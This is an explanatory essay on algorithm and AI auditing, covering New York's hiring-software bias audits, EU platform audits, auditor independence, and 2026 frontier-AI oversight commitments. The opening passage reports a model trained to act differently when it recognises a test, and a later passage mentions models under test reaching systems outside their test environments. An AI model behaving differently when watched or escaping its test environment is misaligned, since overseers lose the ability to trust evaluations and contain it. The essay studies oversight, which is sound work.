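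*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The refusal was useful because a clean report would have given readers more confidence than the evidence supported.

The lender's auditor can reduce the problem by relying more on records of real decisions and by placing test applications in the ordinary queue, as internal auditors can to test human overseers. Access to the model's internals may also help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, which an auditor limited to queries could not do, they got it to behave during the test as it did with real users.

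## What have legally required algorithm audits achieved?

The laws on algorithm audits require far less than a skilled auditor could do. New York City has enforced a rule on bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union have published yearly audits since 2024. Both have left enough of a record to examine whether auditors did the work and found faults, whether companies then changed their systems, and whether anyone benefited. The evidence gets thinner at each step, and there is hardly any on the last.

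### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies in the city from using certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Employers must commission the audit, but most rent the software from another company, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see how it works or what data it was trained on.

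The auditor calculates how often the software selects candidates of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, and turns these rates into impact ratios. If the software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although the figure might help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination.

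An impact ratio based on the median score can also be a poor guide to who gets hired. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 130 are men and 70 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for legally required audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report. Most of the sampled employers hire graduates of one university, so the rate may differ among other employers. The students also could not see notices that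 employers send only after someone applies.

The numbers do not show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because the city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges for itself whether any of these conditions is met. As a result, two employers can use the same software, but only the one that says it gives the output the most weight has to commission an audit.

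Fourteen of the 267 employers published an audit, but the compliance rate depends on how many employers the law covered. The rate would be 100% if the law covered only those 14, and 10% if it covered 140. Wright and colleagues call a missing report "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it. The employer might not use such software, might not have heard of the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

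The lender could avoid a similar law on credit in the same way. If loan officers formally approved every application, managers could say the officers' judgment counted most, even if the officers almost never disagreed with the software. Wright and colleagues would remove employers' discretion over whether the hiring law applies by extending it to any system that scores or ranks candidates, however the employer says it uses the result.

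### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 2023 sample's reports were below the four-fifths level of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Employers have a financial reason not to publish, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the theoretical maximum fine for non-compliance, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

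For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The conflict with the earlier figure is smaller than it seems, because a single low ratio places an audit in the 53%, and the 2023 reports contained about 30 ratios each on average.

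Even these figures may understate the gaps, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an employer's software selects 600 of 1,000 men and 540 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the employer does not know the sex of another 200 applicants. If all 200 were women and the software rejected them all, the result would be

*women's selection rate = 540 ÷ (1,000 + 200) = 45%*

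*impact ratio = 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75*

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70% of them could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption about missing applicants is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits contained almost no information about the software's effects. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used such data. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores.

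### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city department's enforcement of the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

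Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because employers' discretion makes such evidence hard to find even if many of them break the law. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the 17 violations the Comptroller had identified.

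Both reviews covered only companies that had published something. An employer that ignored the law completely was therefore less likely to attract attention than one that posted a flawed audit.

### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act gives companies less room to exempt themselves. The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the list. Article 37 requires each designated service to commission an annual independent audit of its compliance with the Act. The audited duties range from handling complaints to limiting the harm that recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, may do to society.

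The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, or explains why it cannot reach one. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits.

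| Result | Reports published in late 2024 | Reports published in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

A single failed obligation makes a service's overall opinion negative, so the overall opinions look worse than the detailed results. Google reports that its auditor found its five services compliant with 331 of 352 obligations (94%) in the second round, yet all five received a negative overall opinion. The obligation that platforms failed most often was to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how they could contest the decision. On that obligation, 43% of the opinions were negative.

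The improvement on individual obligations is harder to interpret. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself. Its percentages also leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion, so a platform's percentage can improve because its auditor stops giving opinions on the difficult ones.

This may have happened at X, the social media platform. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions on how it assessed and reduced risks to society. X had not properly examined how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. It refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed an industry group's advice to withhold opinions on many matters that the Commission is investigating. By KPMG's count, X then had no negative opinions on individual obligations.

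EY had used the same approach at Facebook, where it gave no opinion on 14 provisions because the Commission might have evidence that EY had not seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds nothing in Article 37 that permits this. Holznagel has the better argument, since an auditor can reach a conclusion on the available evidence and state its limits, as FTI did. If the auditor gives no opinion, the public loses an independent view of the obligations that a company is most likely to have broken.

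The audits were also weak on algorithms. For YouTube, EY gave no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". For Facebook, EY's audit criteria mostly repeated the text of the Act and added Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. Campaigners had complained that Facebook offered a feed without profiling but did not keep that setting after users chose it. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention this, probably because it had never worked out what a real choice between feeds would require.

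### Did the Commission act on the auditors' findings?

In its rules on these audits, the European Commission describes them as an important tool for supervising platforms. According to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026), by December 2026 the Commission had fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million, a total of €870 million.

These fines do not match the auditors' conclusions closely. The Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, while it was still investigating the risk duties on which FTI had judged X most harshly. Temu had not published an audit by then. AliExpress's first auditor had withheld its opinion on the risk duties. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) also announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act. TikTok's first auditor, KPMG, had likewise skipped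 several provisions under investigation.

Audit findings and Commission decisions were never likely to match closely, because auditors often withhold opinions on matters the Commission is investigating. The Commission also bases its decisions on its own legal findings, as Albert points out, so even a fine that agreed with an audit would not show that the audit led to it. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the Act works, which could address the withheld opinions.

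### Did systems change, and did anyone benefit?

There is some evidence that companies changed their systems. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York to comply with the law. In Europe, some auditors separately classified faults that a platform had fixed during the audit, and KPMG found that negative opinions on the transparency of recommender systems disappeared in the second round of audits. The European evidence is better because it identifies specific repairs, although platforms might have made some of them without an audit.

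New York's audit reports rarely show whether software has improved from one year to the next. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 audit reports from 2023 with a counterpart from 2024, but many did not identify the software version. If an impact ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had improved the software or different people had applied.

No study has measured whether Local Law 144 reduced hiring discrimination or whether the European audits made platform users better off. Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can measure Local Law 144's effect on discrimination while it remains unclear which employers the law covers. A drop in the use of automated tools would not show that the law reduced discrimination in New York, because the people who screen candidates instead might be equally biased. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* cites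 a 2017 review of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years.

Lawmakers could make such a study possible by introducing audits in stages. For example, a state could require audits of a randomly chosen half of its consumer lenders a year before the rest, and compare the two halves' approval rates, interest rates and defaults.

### HireVue and the charge of audit-washing

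Critics worry that audits can do harm as well as achieve too little. One concern is audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look acceptable. The best-known example is the voluntary audit of a single assessment at the hiring-software company HireVue. The auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), concluded that the assessment met the legal standard for non-discrimination and discussed possible improvements with staff and outsiders. ORCAA acknowledged that its audit was not representative of HireVue's models.

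According to Brookings, HireVue misrepresented an audit in a 2021 press release as covering much more than it did, and let people read the report only under a nondisclosure agreement, which made the claim hard to check. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, could also use the word "audit" for a review in which Northeastern University researchers had examined seven of its models, using its data and source code, and kept the right to publish.

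Local Law 144 narrows this difference by requiring every auditor to calculate the same ratios and every covered employer to publish them. Employers that use HireVue's tools have published these ratios. But the law lets employers pool their data, and Gerchick and colleagues think the reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies probably repeat some of the same results. Someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell how well the figures describe JetBlue's own hiring.

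Required audits can produce the same exaggerated claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not state how many applicants were in each group. Before the first European round of audits, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms might reduce ambitious methods to standard routines, and the first reports largely confirmed this.

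Defenders reply that even poor early audits are worth having because they create records, skills and grounds for enforcement. The claim about records is well supported. Facebook's audit showed that the company blocked repeat offenders only after seven violations in a year, and then for just 24 hours. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how European regulators searched the first reports for recurring risks. Scott and Jahangir have since built a searchable library of the reports, which now extend to a third round (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). In New York, the city and the Comptroller took the 32 companies they checked from lists that researchers had compiled from published audits.

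The evidence on auditors' skills is weaker. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors in New York, but a firm can sell many audits without getting better at them. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. This is plausible but hard to observe from outside the company.

The enforcement argument is the weakest so far. The Comptroller used published audits to identify 17 specific leads, but the city declined to investigate them fully. X rejected its auditor's criticism and replaced the auditor, and a year later the Commission had still not ruled on the conduct in question. The critics are therefore right that the public learns little about a system from the word "audited". Abolishing the audits would still be a mistake, because researchers would lose the records that exposed these weaknesses.

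### What the laws ask of boards

Local Law 144 gives directors no role. An employer's human resources department can commission the audit and post the summary without telling the board, so even a very low impact ratio may never reach directors as a red flag.

Article 41 of the Digital Services Act requires each designated service to have an independent compliance function whose head reports directly to the management body, meaning the board or its equivalent. The management body must oversee this function and, at least once a year, review the company's risk policies. KPMG reports that auditors' criticisms under this article in the first round included the lack of a formal management body and too little involvement in the audit. But Article 37 does not require directors to choose the auditor or to respond to its findings themselves.

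If a similar law applied to the lender, its audit committee could close this gap by requiring managers to give it each full audit, including every obligation on which the auditor gave no opinion, before the company published a summary.

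## How can auditors be kept independent of the companies they audit?

A full report is of little use to the audit committee if the auditor softened it to keep the client. In most audits, the audited company

- chooses the auditor, and can look for a lenient one;
- decides which systems and questions the audit covers;
- controls access to records and staff;
- pays the fee;
- often decides what to publish;
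- can hire someone else next time, as X did after FTI's harsh opinions.

Pymetrics helped frame the questions for its own audit, as Raji and colleagues point out. It also paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audited HireVue, said in an interview that she could not insist on publication because clients "simply won't hire me".

Suppose the lender pays its auditor $400,000 a year and would normally keep the firm for another four years. A harsh report then puts $1.6 million of future fees at risk. An auditor who cared only about money would soften the report if

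*future fees × added risk of dismissal > chance of exposure × cost of exposure*

If losing a client would cost an auditor $1.6 million and a harsh report raises the risk of dismissal by 50 percentage points, the expected loss from writing that report is $800,000. If being exposed for softening the report would cost the auditor $10 million, a 1% chance of exposure makes the expected loss from softening only $100,000, so the auditor has a financial reason to soften it. At a 20% chance of exposure, that expected loss rises to $2 million, and the honest report becomes the better financial choice. Auditors can also drift towards a client's view without weighing these losses. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

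### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Private auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all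 the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new scheme and left the rest under the old rules. Under the new scheme,

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
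- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but 59% did in the repeat readings. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat readings.

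Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new scheme cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported violations more often at the plants in the new scheme, where their incentives were different. Better auditors therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants in the new scheme than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this pattern. When it acted on readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less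 than 10% for readings under 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They tested it as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests it helped, but all the auditors in the scheme received it at once. They also warn that the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

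### What carries over to AI audits

Algorithm auditors face the same temptation, and the experiment suggests that changing who hires, pays and checks them could matter more than finding more honest people. It also suggests that accurate reports change behaviour mainly where someone will act on them. New York's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio, so even an honest audit exposes an employer to little more than embarrassment or a lawsuit.

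Some AI audit work is easier to recheck than pollution readings, because the data doesn't change from day to day. A second firm could repeat the calculation on the lender's log of one month's car-loan decisions and should get exactly the same impact ratio, 0.75. If a regulator had a second firm repeat 20% of such calculations, inventing figures would be very risky for auditors.

But repeating a calculation does not reveal what the auditor left out. A second firm that repeated ORCAA's narrow audit of HireVue might have found nothing wrong with it. Many weak AI audits are too narrow in this way, so whoever assigns the auditor should also set the scope. Judgments are harder to recheck than calculations. Two competent, honest auditors could disagree about whether the lender's risk team reviews model updates carefully enough.

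Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and each visit took about a day, but an algorithm auditor might need weeks to understand the lender's data. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a lot about each client. If the lender's auditor served a single three-year term that the lender could neither end early nor renew, the auditor would have time to learn the system and no future fees from the lender to protect.

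### What changed after Enron

American lawmakers had tried more cautiously to solve this problem in financial auditing. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron, and Raji and colleagues note that many people blame the bad accounts partly on Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client.

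The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the choice of auditor away from managers. At a listed company, an audit committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. The Act also bars auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial software. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register audit firms, inspect their work and discipline them.

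The evidence for inspecting auditors is fairly good. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which PCAOB inspections improved audits by driving weaker audit firms out of the market. In another, auditors subject to inspection did better work than auditors the PCAOB could not inspect, most of whom were abroad.

Rotation has weaker support. The Act requires companies to have a new lead audit partner periodically. One study found few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change. A new partner may notice what the last one missed but knows less about the client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change audit firms, not just partners, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

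The company still pays the auditor even when its audit committee does the hiring. At the lender, having the committee hire the algorithm auditor would protect the auditor from the head of lending but not from the directors, who may also want a favourable report if they approved the system or fear a lawsuit. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore reduces managers' influence over the auditor more than it reduces the company's. The Act's rules also cover only audits of accounts, so the lender's board would have to adopt similar rules for algorithm audits.

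### Proposals for AI, and what has become law

Raji and colleagues propose a board to oversee AI auditors, modelled partly on the PCAOB. It could set standards, require companies to rotate auditors, ban auditors from selling other services and discipline those who broke the rules. The researchers also see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund, and cite the Gujarat results.

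They prefer accreditation by a professional body to state licences, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services and often fails to improve their quality. Accreditation also gives auditors something to lose. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw it from an auditor who certifies a food supplier later linked to a disease outbreak.

Auditors who work without a company's invitation can face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements, and Instagram threatened legal action against AlgorithmWatch, a German group. According to Stanford HAI, Raji proposes that the Federal Trade Commission share its existing powers of access with certified auditors and that the law protect them from retaliation.

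State legislatures took up parts of this programme in 2026.

| Law | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Bars unregistered auditors from selling the AI audits it covers | Signed in September; the ban starts in 2029 |
| California, SB 813 | Sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations | Signed in September; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
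| Virginia, SB 384 and HB 797 | Orders a study of such organisations | Signed in April |

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of such developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it would not cover the lender. The auditor must be free of specified conflicts of interest (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must give it to the state and publish a redacted version. This makes it harder for a company to hide a bad audit, but the company still hires the auditor.

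California's register of auditors is a modest form of accreditation. The summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions fees, disclosures and rules on independence, but no test of competence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer a case to the attorney general. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from working for a company in the 12 months before or after auditing it. The final law bans any relationship likely to impair auditors' independence, but it bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only during the audit. An auditor could apparently give a company a favourable report and accept a job there days later.

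An independent verification organisation is an expert body outside government that checks whether AI systems meet agreed standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted California's SB 813, says these bodies must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. The version of the bill described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law leaves the scheme to an existing agency. Fathom (2026), which sponsored the California bill, reports that Virginia's law only requires a legislative commission to evaluate the idea.

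Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that California's approach was a "first step" towards a system with more required audits. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement. Neither Illinois's audit requirement nor California's register includes random assignment or payment from a common fund, the central features of the Gujarat scheme.

### A small and young profession

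In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an early survey of people involved in AI auditing. They received 152 responses, including 56 from people who had taken part in an audit, and interviewed 10 leading figures. Most respondents were American, and the results may not represent the whole field.

The auditors had little power over the companies they examined. About 80% had recommended changes that companies did not make, and 65% lacked a commitment from companies to fix the problems they found. Among outside contractors, 58% lacked necessary access to data or technical details, a problem that no in-house auditor reported. Although 82% of respondents wanted companies to be required to disclose audit results, only four of the 43 auditors asked for examples of their work supplied a link to any results. Confidentiality agreements often prevented the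 others from doing so.

In a survey on algorithm audits, only 7% used a standardised set of methods and tools, and one interviewee said there were "literally no standards". Since then, ISO has published a standard for the bodies that certify AI management systems, and lawmakers in New York, the EU and Illinois have adopted audit requirements. Such requirements had the support of 95% of respondents, though more than a third of those respondents did audits and stood to gain work. Formal accreditation was among their three least popular proposals, partly because it could exclude journalists and community groups, but California is now building a register of auditors.

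The profession's membership is also changing. Terzis and colleagues described a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. The large accounting firms that dominated the first European platform audits can afford to lose a client, but they also have more consulting services to sell.

Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of auditors. Suppose eight firms can audit the lender's system. If three sell the lender other services, one helped validate its model and one has served its full term, only three are left. Those three may be busy, and a small group of firms may come to expect work from one another's clients. Training could enlarge the pool without lowering standards. Raji and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which training and peer review made food safety inspectors more accurate and consistent. They also propose opening certification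 to law firms, journalists and public interest groups as well as academics.

### Liability for auditors and protection for companies

Holding auditors liable for careless work would give them a financial reason to avoid lenient reports, but someone has to sue. A lender could sue its auditor under their contract, but has little reason to challenge a report that was too favorable. Applicants who were refused loans have more reason to sue, but they have no contract with the auditor, and American and British courts have generally limited negligence claims against auditors by outsiders. To protect applicants through liability, lawmakers would have to give them a right to sue or let a regulator fine the auditor.

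Heavy liability would also drive some auditors out of a field that already has too few, and lead others to narrow or withhold their conclusions, as BDO did on many of X's obligations. A regulator could instead fine auditors for specific failures, such as inventing data or hiding a conflict of interest, without penalizing honest disagreements.

An audit may also protect the company from liability. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version of the bill might have helped developers of certified models defend themselves in civil lawsuits. McNerney's office does not list this protection among the main elements of the final law.

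Supporters of legal protection can point to companies' reluctance to allow audits. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that companies avoided audits for fear of what they would find, and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". Cooley warns AI developers that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and advises them to review which parts of the process legal privilege might cover.

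But protecting companies from claims makes a lenient auditor more valuable to them. In the insurance example, the lender's expected harm is $200,000 a year, so a certificate that blocked every claim would be worth $200,000 a year to the lender, even if the audit was poor. Its applicants would lose the right to compensation because of a report they had no part in commissioning.

Where the law requires an audit, lawmakers do not need to offer companies immunity for having one. For voluntary audits, they could reduce the fine for a fault that the company found through the audit, reported promptly and repaired, while still letting applicants sue. A lender, for example, would then gain more from an auditor who found a fault in its car loans than from one who missed it.

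## What oversight have the leading AI developers accepted?

Six leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to submit to outside audits, before any American law required them to. Unlike the lender's faults, the faults these audits look for cannot be expressed as an impact ratio. They include the danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon or break into another company's computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

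### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Four of the executives run the companies they signed for: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia). Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI as its president, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

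Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the short text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that faults are fixed;
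- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The lender's chain of checks has the same shape, and the accord applies it to the behaviour of AI models.

The accord lacks most of the terms that would make it demanding. It sets no deadlines, and its only audit criterion is whether controls are "operating as intended", with each company deciding what its controls are intended to do. A developer that intended to monitor only one conversation in a thousand could pass by doing so. Companies do not have to publish their audits, and they face no penalty for breaking their promises. The accord gives no one the power to stop a release. The board committee must ensure that faults are fixed, but a company could release a model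 before fixing them.

The four layers also cover only the developer. If the lender rented an AI agent from one of these companies, it would still need its own audit of how the agent treats applicants.

### The December deadlines

The companies agreed on dates at a 3 December meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments the White House published that evening.

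| What each company is to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors, as a committee, to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

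Awkwardly, the auditors will be in place a month before the standards. A good auditor could use that month to criticise the drafts. But the companies will write the standards, and an auditor who only checks compliance cannot object that the standards are too low.

No date has been set for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies "will aim" to meet the deadlines and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" their controls must cover. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

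The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it can do little if a company misses a deadline. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A government can informally press companies that want its contracts and goodwill, but outsiders cannot see this pressure, so they cannot rely on it.

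*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body could supply the missing audit criteria. But unless a public agency supervised it, the audited companies would be setting their own standards, a power American accountants lost much of after Enron.

### "A start" or self-policing?

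Supporters see the accord as proof that the industry can take responsibility without new regulation. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it morally binding.

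Amodei signed the voluntary safety pact but told reporters that it was only "a start". Its text says that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Basu describes the terms more critically as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". A *Newsweek* commentary summarised by Newsroom America argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI (the most advanced models). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing and cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

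The December dates make Amodei's description more credible, because anyone can now check in January whether six companies have hired auditors. The critics' objections still stand, because a company would keep its word even if it hired a lenient auditor, gave it three weeks of access and published nothing.

### Assessors inside the company

Two of the signatories have gone well beyond the accord. In September, Amodei promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators who would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess both Anthropic's finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had started work.

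Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian report on the arrangement (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Interviews under those conditions could reveal problems that formal documents omit, such as a safety team that never had time to read what it approved.

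In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The last three study, among other things, whether models deceive people and how models work internally.

| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of internal risk staff | What each assessor needs for its agreed work |
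| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information |

On paper, METR's terms at Anthropic are stronger. A broad scope lets assessors pursue any problem they find, while an agreed scope can leave areas that no assessor covers. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem.

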